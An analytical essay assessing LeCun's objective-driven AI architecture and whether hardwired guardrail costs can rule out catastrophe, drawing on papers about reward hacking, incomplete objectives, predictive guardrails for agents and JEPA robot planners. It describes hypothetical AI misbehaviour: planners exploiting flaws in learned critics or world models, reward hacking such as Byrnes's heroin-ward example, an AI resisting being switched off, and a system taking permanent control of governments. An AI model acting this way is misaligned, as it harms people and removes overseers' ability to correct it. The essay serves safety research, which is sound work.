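Suppose a user tells the robot to wave goodbye to the children while it is holding the knife. A fine-tuned system will keep its arm still only if its training covered a similar enough case. A planner would predict the arm's path, compute a high guardrail cost and look for another plan, perhaps putting the knife down first. That check doesn't depend on how the request is worded, so unusual prompts are less of a threat.

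LeCun made a more general version of this argument in 2022. Builders can prescribe a behaviour for particular conditions, or give the machine an objective and let it find the behaviour. He considers giving an objective more robust, because a planner can find another way to satisfy it when unexpected conditions make a prescribed behaviour useless.

The system can also estimate the cost of an action before taking it, because the cost function is known in LeCun's design. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) contrasts this with reinforcement learning, in which a system usually has to try an action to find out how good it is.

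Guardrails would be easier to correct, too. If engineers found that a 30-centimetre safety distance was too small, they could change the number to 50, and the new limit would apply to every later plan. With fine-tuning, they would have to train on new examples and hope the change carried over to other situations.

*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an essay about the 2022 paper, adds that explicit plans make a machine easier to supervise. If people could understand the representations in the world model, they could see what the machine was about to do and block any plan that contained a catastrophic state. That condition may be hard to meet, and several readers who replied to the essay doubted it would be. Still, an explicit plan, unlike a fast policy, gives supervisors something to inspect before the machine acts.

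The contrast with language models is less sharp than LeCun's slides suggest. He told Manyika that some systems built on language models already produce many candidate answers and use a separate network to pick the best, which he called "a very primitive form" of search. Developers can also put fixed rules around a language model, such as a block on deleting certain files. These rules usually apply to the action itself, whereas a guardrail in LeCun's design would apply to the action's predicted consequences. A rule against deleting files would not stop an agent from overwriting them, but a guardrail against losing the data would cover both if the world model predicted the loss.

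LeCun's design therefore moves the problem of finite training data to the world model, which learned from a limited number of situations even though the guardrail applies to all of them. This is still an improvement, because one accurate prediction about a swinging arm is useful for every request that involves swinging it.

### Can a guardrail be immutable and adjustable?

The 2022 paper leaves two tensions in the idea of a hardwired cost. One comes from the configurator, a module that prepares all the others for the task at hand, which Meta AI described as executive control. For the knife errand, it might direct perception towards the knife and the person, and set reaching the far side of the room as a subgoal. LeCun called the configurator the "most mysterious" part of his proposal and left open how it would learn to break a complex task into subgoals.

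He wrote that the intrinsic cost must be immutable. But he also defined it as a weighted sum of separate terms,

IC(s) = u₁ × IC₁(s) + u₂ × IC₂(s) + … + uₖ × ICₖ(s)

and let the configurator set the weights, so that the machine could concentrate on different things at different times. In the kitchen example, lowering one weight from 1 to 0.25 was enough to make the robot carry the knife past the person. The configurator could do the same without changing the guardrail's own code, and a weight of zero would switch the guardrail off altogether.

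LeCun partly anticipated this danger. He recommended that the configurator adjust the intrinsic cost only in simple ways, because complex adjustments could make the machine's drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". But his example of a simple adjustment was changing a weight, which is enough to disable a guardrail. The obvious fix is to prevent the configurator from changing the guardrails. LeCun later described them as immutable objective terms, which suggests this fix, but the 2024 slides still include a configurator that "Configures other modules for task", with no mention of an exception for guardrail weights.

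The repair would make the machine less flexible. A robot should handle a knife differently when a toddler is in the room than when it is alone. If the configurator can't adjust the guardrail, the builders have to write such conditions into the guardrail, for example by making the blade's permitted speed depend on the distance to the nearest person.

Fully immutable guardrails would also prevent engineers from correcting mistakes, which LeCun expects them to do. Immutability and correction are compatible if he means that a machine cannot change its own guardrails while running, but its makers can release a new version with better ones. The makers would then need a means of access that the machine cannot use, and the paper does not describe one.

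### Fixed rules and changing representations

The other tension concerns what the guardrail measures. Its input is the list of numbers that the encoder or the world model produces. For example, the fortieth number might track the distance between the blade and the nearest hand, and the guardrail might add a large penalty whenever this number falls below 0.3. After further training, the encoder might use the fortieth number for the brightness of the room instead. The guardrail would then penalise dim light, even though its code had not changed. Real representations spread information over many numbers, but the problem is the same.

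LeCun wants the machine to keep adjusting its world model as it gains experience, so builders could not treat changes in that model as a rare fault. A reader of an essay on his paper worried that the world model could be "a shifting inscrutable mess" and asked how anyone could reliably point to anything in it.

Current planners mostly avoid the difficulty by freezing the parts that produce the representation. *UniJEPA* freezes its encoder before training the planner's predictor, while *JEPA-Shield* and *WARP-JEPA* start from frozen world models. Freezing keeps the meaning of the numbers stable, but it also prevents the encoder from learning to represent anything new. That may be acceptable for a machine that sorts parts in a factory, but it is a serious limitation for one meant to match human intelligence.

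Direct sensors are a partial alternative. A robot can measure many of LeCun's examples of intrinsic cost, such as excessive force on a joint or a low battery, without a learned representation. But a force sensor measures only what is happening now. To reject a plan in advance, the system has to use its world model to predict what the sensor would read.

*JEPA-Shield* adds trained networks that translate the representation into physical terms. One converts the predicted states into the relative motion of objects, and another estimates which regions of space are currently unsafe. Builders can then state a permanent rule in ordinary units, such as keeping a blade 30 centimetres from any person. The rule's effect still depends on networks that learned from data and would need retraining whenever the encoder changed. Engineers can check the networks' distance estimates against measured distances,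 but they have no comparable way to check submission to humans, which LeCun named in 2025 as one of the two guardrails that matter most.

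## Can anyone write guardrails that rule out catastrophe?

A guardrail that keeps a robot's blade 30 centimetres from people needs only one line of code, once the system can predict distances. If d is the predicted distance in metres between the blade and the nearest person, the guardrail cost is

guard(s) = max(0, 0.3 − d)

which is zero at a safe distance and rises as the blade gets closer. Engineers can test it with a dummy and a tape measure. LeCun gave other examples of this kind in 2022, such as a high cost for being close to fire or extreme heat. Rules about force, speed, temperature and distance take work to get right, but it is ordinary engineering work.

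A catastrophe could happen without breaking any rule of this kind. An AI system could take permanent control of the world's governments and companies by sending messages, making payments and hiring people, without moving an arm. To forbid that outcome, builders would need a function that assigns a high cost to any predicted state of the world in which people have permanently lost control. No sensor measures whether people have lost control, because that depends on whether they could still reverse what the system had done, and on whether they had understood it and freely agreed to it.

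Deaths are easier to define than loss of control, but a guardrail against them is still hard to write. Any realistic plan for running a large hospital has predicted outcomes in which some patients die. A limit of zero deaths would rule out every plan, and a looser rule has to distinguish deaths the plan causes from deaths it fails to prevent.

| Guardrail | What the system has to predict | How engineers could check the prediction |
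|---|---|---|
| Keep the blade away from people | A distance | Measure it |
| Don't run people over | The paths of a vehicle and of pedestrians | Run trials with dummies |
| Don't cause suffering | What people feel | Ask them, although they may be unable to answer or afraid to |
| Leave people in control | Whether people could still change course years later | No agreed test exists |

In 2025, LeCun called empathy and submission to humans the two essential guardrails. Both belong in the bottom half of the table, and he has given much more detail about the top half.

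### The code that LeCun left out

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Steven Byrnes asked exactly what code should go into the intrinsic cost. Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give brain-like AI safe motives, answered that nobody knows. LeCun's 2022 paper has only a few phrases on kindness. It mentions feeling good at other people's joy, finding human company and praise rewarding, and finding human pain unpleasant, but it gives no procedure for turning any of these into a number. Byrnes also thinks that other drives in the paper, such as hunger and curiosity, would work against human control.

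He filled the gap with a procedure of his own, while allowing that LeCun might have meant something else:

1. A robot with a camera and a microphone moves about, perhaps at random, and records what it sees and hears.
2. Paid workers rate the video frames from 1 to 10 on five questions. Is the robot interacting with humans? Are nearby humans experiencing joy? Is the robot in human company? Is a human praising it? Is a human in pain?
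3. The builders combine the ratings into one score, in which pain counts against the robot and the other four count in its favour.
4. They train a neural network to predict this score for any frame, freeze the network so that it can't change, and install it in the intrinsic cost.

Then he described a world in which the AI has strapped people into beds and put them on endless drips of morphine and heroin. In their delirium, they keep thanking the AI for leaving the drip on. If the score is the sum of the four good ratings minus the rating for pain, a pleasant family dinner might get 8, 7, 10 and 3, minus 1 for pain, which makes 27. The world with the drips gets four 10s, minus 1 for pain, which makes 39.

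Byrnes offered the heroin ward as one of a nearly infinite number of odd cases in which the score would come out wrong, not as a prediction of what LeCun's design would lead to. He pointed out that a system would not necessarily pursue a high-scoring state just because it exists. He isn't trying to get heroin, for example, although he would presumably enjoy it. But a planner also scores states it only imagines, so it might find out how well the ward scores without ever having seen one.

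Byrnes anticipated the defence that LeCun wrote a vision paper, in which every component is only a sketch. He argued that nobody would accept a plan to bioengineer a new intelligent species if it included only a few sentences on whether the species would care about people. He also worried that if researchers solve everything else first, they could end up knowing how to build capable machines that are indifferent to people, but not how to build friendly ones. I find this convincing as a criticism of the paper, though it doesn't show that the problem is insoluble, and Byrnes doesn't claim that it is.

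### Two problems of generalisation

Byrnes's frozen network has learned from a limited set of rated frames, and a capable AI will encounter, or create, situations unlike any of them. The network will still produce a score, but nobody can be sure that the score will mean anything. In one of Byrnes's examples, the AI gets high scores from watching films of happy people, so it starts making its own. While adjusting the settings in its editing software, it discovers that certain strange textures produce enormously high scores. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. The AI can't alter the frozen network, but it has found a flaw in it. The films themselves are harmless, but the AI could become dangerous if someone wanted to switch them off.

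The critic has a similar problem with states unlike any in its memory, and a system that can invent new technology will consider plans that lead to such states. The critic will underestimate the cost of some of these plans. Because the planner searches for plans with a low predicted cost, it will tend to choose the ones whose costs are most underestimated. The system would rate such a plan as an excellent solution, even though an outside observer would see it as exploiting a glitch.

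The more plans a system searches, the more it tends to overrate the one it picks. Suppose all the available plans are equally good, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. If the system considers only one plan, the average error is zero. If it picks the best-looking of 1,000 plans, that plan will look about 3.2 points better than it is, on average, and the best-looking of a million will look about 4.9 points better, even though the critic is equally accurate in all three cases. Real errors are not independent, but the direction of the effect is the same.

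A reader of the essay objected that in LeCun's design the cost module receives the world model's abstract representations, not raw video. Byrnes conceded that this might lessen the first problem. But the workers would then have to rate the AI's internal states instead of pictures. If someone feels physically well but is in psychological distress, the right rating may depend on whether the AI's representation is about the physical well-being or the distress, and the workers might be unable to tell.

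LeCun could make the better objection that Byrnes wrote about drives, which the system tries to satisfy as fully as possible, whereas a hard guardrail only has to be met. A system with a task and a hard constraint has no reason to seek out extreme joy. This removes the incentive to create the heroin ward, but some of the pressure toward bad plans remains. A system might have to run a care home as cheaply as possible while keeping the residents' predicted distress below a limit. Sedating everyone might be the cheapest way to comply. The planner still searches for cheap plans that pass, and plans that pass when they shouldn't can be among the cheapest.

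### When is an incomplete objective dangerous?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this pressure mathematically. In the model, people care about several things that compete for limited resources, and a robot's objective includes only some of them. If the robot settles on a final state, everything the objective omits will be at its minimum, because as long as any of an omitted good is left, the robot can trade a little of it for more of something the objective includes.

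Their example is a system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the platform starts with 3 units each of revenue and engagement and 6.4 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 18.8. The designers tell the system to maximise revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. As the system shifts resources evenly towards these two, the total first rises to 20, when all four are at 5. The designers would have good reason to be pleased at this point. But the total then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.1 each and the other two are at zero.

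The damage in this example is limited. But in their main theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that pursuing any fixed, incomplete objective will eventually make people worse off without limit, under two conditions. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either physically impossible or bad for people. The second is that something the objective omits can fall far enough.

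The second condition helps LeCun's argument when the machine is narrow. A robot that sorts parts in a factory can barely affect a community's well-being, however long it optimises, so it hardly matters that its objective leaves well-being out. But a system that runs a large company could affect a community's well-being a great deal.

A guardrail such as a hard lower limit on diversity would keep the platform's diversity from reaching zero, even though the objective still ignored it. Builders could set such limits for everything they could name and measure. But the goods they forgot would remain unprotected, and the system would have to take its resources from those.

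Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied the related question of whether an imperfect objective, which they call a proxy, could be good enough. A proxy is hackable if switching from one way of behaving to another can raise the proxy score while lowering the score on the true objective.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. If the owner rewards it for both the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less. Leaving the kitchen out of the reward is safe here, but it would not be if the kitchen were worth much more than the other rooms.

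The safe case depends on the robot always doing the same thing, and it fails if the robot may also act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true objective. One that always cleans just the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true objective, so the proxy ranks the two in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that when a system can choose from all possible policies, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true objective does, and useless ones that rank all policies equally.

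They proved that if there is only a finite number of policies, some imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this theorem and reports that its own theory, which also covers errors in learned world models, has no equivalent guarantee. In any case, the theorem doesn't give builders a way to recognise an unhackable proxy, because checking one requires knowing the true objective.

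These results are less damning than they may sound because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, a system will not necessarily hack a hackable proxy. Their definition counts a dishwashing robot's objective as hackable if the robot could solve climate change and get no credit for it, which is unlikely to come up while it is learning to wash dishes. They cite earlier experiments in which deliberately flawed objectives led to hacking in five of nine settings. They also recommend restricting how hard a system optimises or what it may do, and hard guardrails do the latter. But the guardrails have to be tight, since the theorem still applies if the permitted policies include some continuous range of random behaviour.

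*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking more narrowly, as optimising a proxy in a way that leaves people worse off than some baseline behaviour would, such as typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method for repairing a proxy rules out hacking in this sense. This is encouraging for machines that do jobs people already do safely, but it is unclear what the safe baseline would be for a system that manages a whole economy or does research no human could do.

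### Many simple rules

LeCun favors many simple guardrails, and he has never proposed writing all of human values into one function. His approach has an advantage because forbidding an outcome is easier than specifying a good one; for example, builders can forbid mass killing without a theory of what makes a life good.

Overlapping guardrails can also cover one another's gaps. If ten guardrails each miss one harmful plan in ten, and their failures are independent, only one harmful plan in ten billion gets past all of them. This is a strong defence against accidents. It is weaker against a planner that searches for plans that best meet its objective while passing the guardrails, and weaker still if all ten rely on the same world model, because one wrong prediction could then make them all fail at once.

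Simple rules might do more if they limited a system's reach instead of trying to describe catastrophe. Builders could limit how much money a system spends, how many messages it sends, which computers it connects to and how long it runs. A computer can check all of these, so nobody has to define human welfare. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give this idea some theoretical support. They proved that if a robot leaves everything its objective omits unchanged, and the objective values the rest correctly, then any gain on the objective is a real gain for people. But they also warned that it is hard to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of things.

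Limits like these may be enough for narrow machines. A warehouse robot with weak motors, a short list of permitted actions and no internet connection isn't going to end human control of anything, however flawed its objective is.

LeCun expects future systems to do much more, however. He told Manyika that AI will work like "a staff of diligent research assistants" and may be better than people at scientific research, but that "we will still be their boss". A boss can choose the research topic without knowing which results are safe to use. A spending cap, for example, would not stop a system from recommending a dangerous new molecule. If a chemist made the molecule on that advice, it could cause harm even though the system had stayed within every limit. A guardrail could prevent this only if it covered what people were likely to do with the advice, which again requires judgements about human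 behaviour and welfare.

Systems that run organisations need to spend money, hire people and sign contracts, so builders would have to relax the limits that kept the systems safe. Tight limits could probably rule out catastrophe, but they would also remove much of the usefulness that makes people want such systems.

### Laws and instincts

In 2023, LeCun compared designing objectives to making laws. Laws are incomplete and people find loopholes in them, yet societies manage fairly well. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) similarly compares designing AI to drafting contracts. Both require people to translate what they want into something they can implement, and some of it gets lost.

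The comparison with laws supports LeCun in one way, since it shows that rules can be useful without being complete. But laws work partly because judges interpret them in light of what legislators probably meant, and because most people would refrain from murder even if a drafting error made it legal. A system that minimises a cost function subject to guardrails has neither of these protections unless its builders add them. It is more like a company with very good tax lawyers. People can live with tax avoidance because governments can close the loophole the following year, but that would be too late for a loophole that had led to a catastrophe.

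According to The Decoder, LeCun also described his guardrails as the AI equivalent of evolved instincts and drives, such as parental care. He added that, as a side effect of the parental instinct, humans and many other species protect helpless or cute creatures of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat.

His best reason for thinking that the problem has a solution is that something in the human brain produces kindness, and it must be simple enough to have evolved. Byrnes agrees, and guesses that the brain's equivalent of an intrinsic cost would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode, or perhaps a few thousand, but certainly not millions. But nobody knows what those lines are. He also thinks the code alone may not be enough, and that making a kind person may require growing up with a human body in a human community, which builders could hardly reproduce for an AI.

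LeCun's example also counts against his argument, because affection for puppies is a hardwired drive responding to something it did not evolve for. The result here is charming, but the same process makes people crave things that harm them. The instinct to look after the helpless also doesn't stop people from eating animals. If builders gave AI such an instinct, they would need to know in advance which creatures it would cover and how strongly it would compete with the system's other goals.

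LeCun's remaining reply is that engineers will correct their guardrails when they find mistakes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can work in principle. In their model, people who regularly replace an incomplete objective with a better one can keep making gains if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates, and doesn't interfere with the updates. People must also be able to survive the first serious mistake. That is a reasonable assumption about a kitchen robot, but it can't be taken for granted with a system that has wide control over an organisation's money and computers.

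### Leventov's altruism controller

In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, Roman Leventov (2023) responded to Byrnes's criticisms by proposing to add a module called an altruism controller to H-JEPA, the hierarchical version of LeCun's architecture. The controller would learn how much of the cost in each kind of situation normally comes from concern for people and how much from practical matters such as saving battery power. Practical matters should dominate when a robot plans the exact movement of its arm, but the effect on people should usually matter more when it plans its whole day. If a plan for the day depended unusually heavily on acquiring power or resources, the controller would raise an alarm, and the system would reconsider at a higher level or change its configuration.

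This could catch a system that was starting to put its own needs first, but it wouldn't help much with a mistaken idea of what is good for people. The heroin ward scores so well on joy, praise and company that the controller would register a plan driven almost entirely by concern for humans. Leventov also wanted the controller to react to completely new situations. That might stop the first heroin ward, but only if the plan were then judged by a better standard than the original score.

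To provide such standards, Leventov suggested adding many trained components to the critic to judge whether a plan showed good practice in ethics, psychology, game theory and other disciplines. He acknowledged that people disagree about these subjects, that the controller might fail, and that the design would not be provably safe, although he noted that RLHF isn't either. He thought it would take an enormous amount of new science, probably more than people could produce without help from AI. Byrnes replied that even if only one person's opinions counted, he would still have no idea what code to write.

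I think Leventov has made the design more plausible by adding a way to notice when something is wrong. But his proposal also shows that the design is far from ready. If adequate guardrails need major advances in ethics and cognitive science, and the first objective-driven systems arrive within a few years, the guardrails are unlikely to exist by then.

### Concepts learned from human data

A quicker way to get the missing concepts might be to take them from a model trained on human data. In the comments on Byrnes's essay, Peter McCluskey suggested training a network on text and on videos of human body language, then using it to predict how good or bad a person would feel in a given situation. Another reader explained that builders could train a small classifier on the internal representations of a model that predicts video, using a modest number of examples rated by people. Byrnes replied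 that any competent engineer would already do this, and that the unsolved problem is a different one.

He may have been too quick to dismiss the benefit. A better question would also help. Another commenter suggested that the network predict how people today would judge an outcome if they knew all about it and nobody had manipulated them, instead of measuring joy. People today would be horrified by the heroin ward. Byrnes accepted that LeCun's phrase about joy was badly thought through and easy to improve, but said that neither he nor anyone else had a version that gave strong reason to expect safety.

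Language models have since made the concepts much easier to obtain. Given a plain description of the ward, a current model would recognise it as an atrocity and could explain why. Many people worried that AI would lack this understanding of human values, which is no longer the main obstacle. Builders could use such a model as a judge inside the guardrail, but another network would have to translate the world model's representation of each predicted state accurately into words.

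Under this solution, the judge would learn its standards from examples, as a fine-tuned chatbot does, so LeCun's objection about the long tail of untrained cases would apply to it too. Freezing the judge would stop its standards from changing but wouldn't correct any errors in them. The system would be safe by construction only in the sense that it always consulted the judge, and whether the judge gave the right answer would depend on training.

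Builders could add a rule that the system must reject any plan too different from those the judge has learned to evaluate. This works well for a narrow machine such as a delivery robot, which may be inconvenient if it stops in every unfamiliar situation but won't do much harm. Byrnes sees some promise in the idea for more capable systems too, but he warns that the obvious versions would severely limit a system's ability to learn new things and do research. A useful research system has to propose plans that nobody has thought of before, and the judge is least reliable on those.

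## Do the guardrails hold when the world model is learned and imperfect?

Even if engineers wrote guardrails that excluded every harmful outcome, the planner could apply them only to the states its world model predicts. Suppose a guardrail requires the blade to stay at least 30 centimetres from people. If the world model predicts that the blade will pass 35 centimetres from a bystander but the real distance is 25, the plan satisfies the guardrail and still endangers the bystander.

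The model's errors would be easy to allow for if we knew how large they could get. If predicted distances were never wrong by more than 10 centimetres, engineers could raise the guardrail to 40 centimetres, and the blade would always stay at least 30 centimetres away. But nobody knows such a limit for a large neural network in situations unlike its training data, and a small average error does not rule out an occasional large one.

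Errors also build up, because the model computes each predicted state from the one before. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) proves an upper bound on how far a plan is expected to fall short of the best one, and the bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If errors in distance grew the same way, by 1 centimetre per step, a plan of 1,000 steps would need an extra margin of 10 metres.

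### How a small miss rate becomes a likely failure

Suppose the guardrail check wrongly passes 1% of unsafe plans, and its mistakes are independent of one another. Suppose also that every unsafe plan costs less than any safe one, perhaps because walking past someone is quicker than waiting. The planner picks the cheapest plan that passes, so one mistake is enough. If m is the miss rate and the planner considers n unsafe plans, the chance that at least one passes is

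P = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If a guardrail misses 1% of unsafe plans, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63% for 100 unsafe plans and above 99.9% for 1,000. Searches of this size are normal. The planner in *V-JEPA 2* scored 800 action sequences in each of 10 rounds before every movement. Only some of the sequences a robot considers would be dangerous, however.

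| Unsafe plans considered | Miss rate 1% | Miss rate 0.1% | Miss rate 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1.0% |

The result depends heavily on unsafe plans scoring better than safe ones. If waiting scored better than walking past, the planner would wait even if a thousand dangerous alternatives had passed the check. Many tasks are probably like this, but a guardrail makes no difference on them.

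The assumption that errors are independent is less realistic. A thousand plans for carrying a knife past the same person may differ by only a few centimetres, and the world model would probably get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong. If all the plans share a single error, the chance that any passes is 1%. If they fall into ten families with separate errors, it is about 10%. But if a system meets 100 different situations, with one shared error possible in each, the chance of at least one failure is again 63%.

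The formula can also be too optimistic, because it assumes the search samples plans at random. A planner that improves its plans round by round tends to select plans whose costs are underestimated, so the miss rate can be much higher among its final plans than among plans in general.

Engineers could lower the miss rate by estimating uncertainty, for example by training several world models and rejecting any plan on which they disagree. If this caught nine in ten of the unsafe plans that the first check missed, the miss rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and the planner could consider ten times as many unsafe plans at about the same risk. Engineers could also limit the search. With only 10 unsafe plans and a miss rate of 0.1%, the risk would be about 1%. Both remedies make the system less capable, because it will reject some good but unfamiliar plans and never find others. Comparing models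 also won't catch a mistake that they all learned from the same data.

JEPA world models have generally predicted a single future, with no measure of how uncertain that prediction is. *VJEPA* (2026) proposes a probabilistic version that would represent uncertainty explicitly. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), researchers had so far verified this version only in theory and in toy experiments.

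### Predictive guardrails on language-model agents

Most experiments with predictive guardrails have used language-model agents, in which a large language model directs the use of software tools. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (November 2026), Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that relying more heavily on a world model's predictions did not steadily improve safety.

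The study tested four agents on digital workflows and simulated household tasks. Each agent worked under three arrangements: with no outside predictions, with the option to query a world model about an action's consequences, and with a veto that sent an action back for revision if the world model predicted a violation. The veto is the closest of the three to a hard guardrail. In the main experiments, the same language model served as both agent and world model.

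The digital score in the table measures, out of 100, how well the agent kept to the permitted tools, files and information flows. The household score is the percentage of tasks that the agent completed with its safety confirmed.

| Agent | Digital: no prediction | Digital: optional | Digital: veto | Household: no prediction | Household: optional | Household: veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
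| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

The veto raised all four agents' scores on digital tasks by between 3 and 10 points, but it lowered three of the four agents' scores on household tasks. Some of those losses may be chance. GPT-5.6-Terra's household score was 5.5 points lower when it had the option to consult the world model, even though it never did, and the veto's effects on Qwen and GPT-5.6-Terra were much smaller than that. Gemini's gain of 12.6 points and GLM's loss of 7.1 are harder to attribute to chance.

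The veto also made the models process about 6.3 times as much text on digital tasks and 3.2 times as much on household tasks. GLM's score for completing digital tasks fell from 85.7 to 77.3.

Zhao and colleagues then tested seven prediction models on recorded runs to see how well they predicted violations up to six actions ahead. Several missed many more of the violations beyond the first action, even when their overall accuracy held up. Accuracy can mislead here because most actions are harmless. If 5% of actions are dangerous, a model that never gives a warning is 95% accurate.

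In another experiment, the researchers reversed the predictions, so that the check tended to block safe actions and allow dangerous ones. Qwen's digital safety score rose to 90.1, but its task-completion score fell to 13.7. An agent that can hardly do anything breaks few rules, so a high safety score is impressive only if the agent still completes its tasks.

They also replaced prediction with a trial run, in which the system carried out each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and checked the result. Qwen scored 84.7 for safety, about the same as its 85.1 with ordinary predictions. Knowing the true result of the next action did not prevent violations later in the task. This suggests that better short-range prediction would not be enough, and that a guardrail has to predict further ahead, where predictions are less accurate.

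Other researchers have reported much larger gains. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to predict the immediate and long-term consequences of a computer-using agent's actions. On OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks, the share of tasks in which the agent followed the safety policies rose from 87% to 99%. On WASP, which tests whether instructions hidden in web pages can hijack an agent, that share rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. The agent also completed more tasks on both, so the safety gains did not come from doing less.

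Prediction may account for only part of this improvement. A guardrail that judged actions without predicting their later effects reached 93% on both tests, achieving half of SafePred's gain on OS-Harm and most of its gain on WASP. Prediction should help most with delayed harm, but on the OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, the unprotected agent's compliance was already 93.2%. SafePred raised it to 100%, while the other guardrail made no difference.

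*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested SafePred on recorded runs from four other benchmarks. SafePred did far worse there, intervening in only 14.7% to 37.5% of the unsafe runs. This detection rate isn't directly comparable with the compliance rate, which counts all tasks, including those that would have been safe anyway. Lin and colleagues were also comparing SafePred with their own system. Still, the detection rate is closer to what the worked example needs, and it implies that SafePred missed more than 60% of the unsafe runs.

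DreamGuard resembles LeCun's design more closely, because it predicts future states in a compact learned representation instead of in words. On new runs from the benchmark that supplied its training data, it caught 96.3% of the unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 3.7% of the safe ones. On the three other benchmarks, it caught between 74% and 77%, with false alarms on 10% to 29%. When it guarded a working agent, the safety rate was 72.9%. If a planner's guardrail had an independent 25% chance of missing each unsafe plan, at least one of ten unsafe plans would get through 94% of the time.

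This is only indirect evidence about objective-driven AI. A language-model agent can misread a warning or treat a favourable prediction as permission. In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, the agent took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and published a document without checking further. In LeCun's design, fixed code would enforce the constraint, which would remove this kind of failure. But SafePred's agent proposed one action at a time, while a planner might compare thousands, so it has many more chances to find one that the model wrongly predicts is safe.

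### Robots that plan with JEPA models

Robot experiments come closer to LeCun's design, although the main ones have had no guardrail to test. *V-JEPA 2* reports tests of robot arms in two laboratories, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. The arms always reached a target position. They grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and they moved the cup to a new place in 80% and the box in 65%. For the moving tasks, the researchers gave the planner pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final goal.

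The system was sensitive to the camera's position because it had to work out from the image which way a command would move the arm, and the robot's base was often out of view. The researchers tried several positions by hand until they found one that worked. They also limited each movement to about 13 centimetres, because larger ones were unlike the training data. In one reaching test, the model gave its best score to a movement about half as long as the correct one. That mistake is tolerable when the arm is reaching for a cup and can move again to get closer, but if it brings a blade too close to someone's hand, it may be too late to plan again.

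In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger successor to this system, whose predictor has 8 billion adjustable numbers, on data from 12 kinds of robot. Given only a picture of the final result, a real robot arm grasped an object in 67% of trials, lifted one in 50%, and picked one up and placed it correctly in 27%. The last figure is lower than V-JEPA 2's, but the task was harder because there were no intermediate pictures.

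The most encouraging result for LeCun is that prediction error fell in a regular way as the researchers used more computing power. They fitted the curve

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

where L is the error, C is the amount of computing used in training, and the other letters are constants. A curve fitted to the smaller models predicted the errors of the largest ones well. Developers could therefore estimate how accurate a world model will be before they pay to train it. The constant E is the error that remains however much computing they use, and the largest models were already close to it. Training the models on longer predictions lowered E, so it is not a permanent limit. But L is an average over recorded actions, and a guardrail's reliability depends on the worst errors among the plans that a planner chooses to pursue.

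Abilities also appeared in an awkward order for safety. In simulation, models first learned to control the arm, then to move while holding an object, then to go around an obstacle. Pushing another object towards a target came last, and no model managed it until training had used about 10²² arithmetic operations. Most guardrails concern a robot's effects on other things, especially people, but a robot could be good at moving its arm before its world model could predict those effects.

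### Planners that find the model's mistakes

With a learned world model, a longer search can produce a worse plan. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested planners that search in rounds, as V-JEPA 2's does. After every round, they ran the planner's current choice in a simulator to see whether it would have worked.

In one task, an agent had to get through a door between two rooms. Its plans succeeded in 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds of search, but only 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. According to the model's predictions, the plans kept getting better the whole time. At 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In some cases, the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal when it would actually end up on the wrong side of the wall.

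This example arose partly because some recorded positions in the training data did not match the images. But Tian and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere. In seven of the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner they tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that the planner had already solved. In the other six, it failed on no more than 8%, so a long search does not always go wrong.

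The model's own scores were almost useless for spotting the bad plans. Given one plan that worked and one that failed, using the predicted cost to pick out the failure worked about 51% of the time on the door task, where guessing would work 50% of the time. Measures of how unfamiliar the predicted states looked did little better. This is a serious problem for rejecting plans when the model is uncertain. The planner had selected plans whose predicted futures looked normal, so there was often nothing unusual to detect. Restricting actions to the range in the training data helped in some cases, but the planner could still combine ordinary actions into a sequence whose outcome the model predicted incorrectly.

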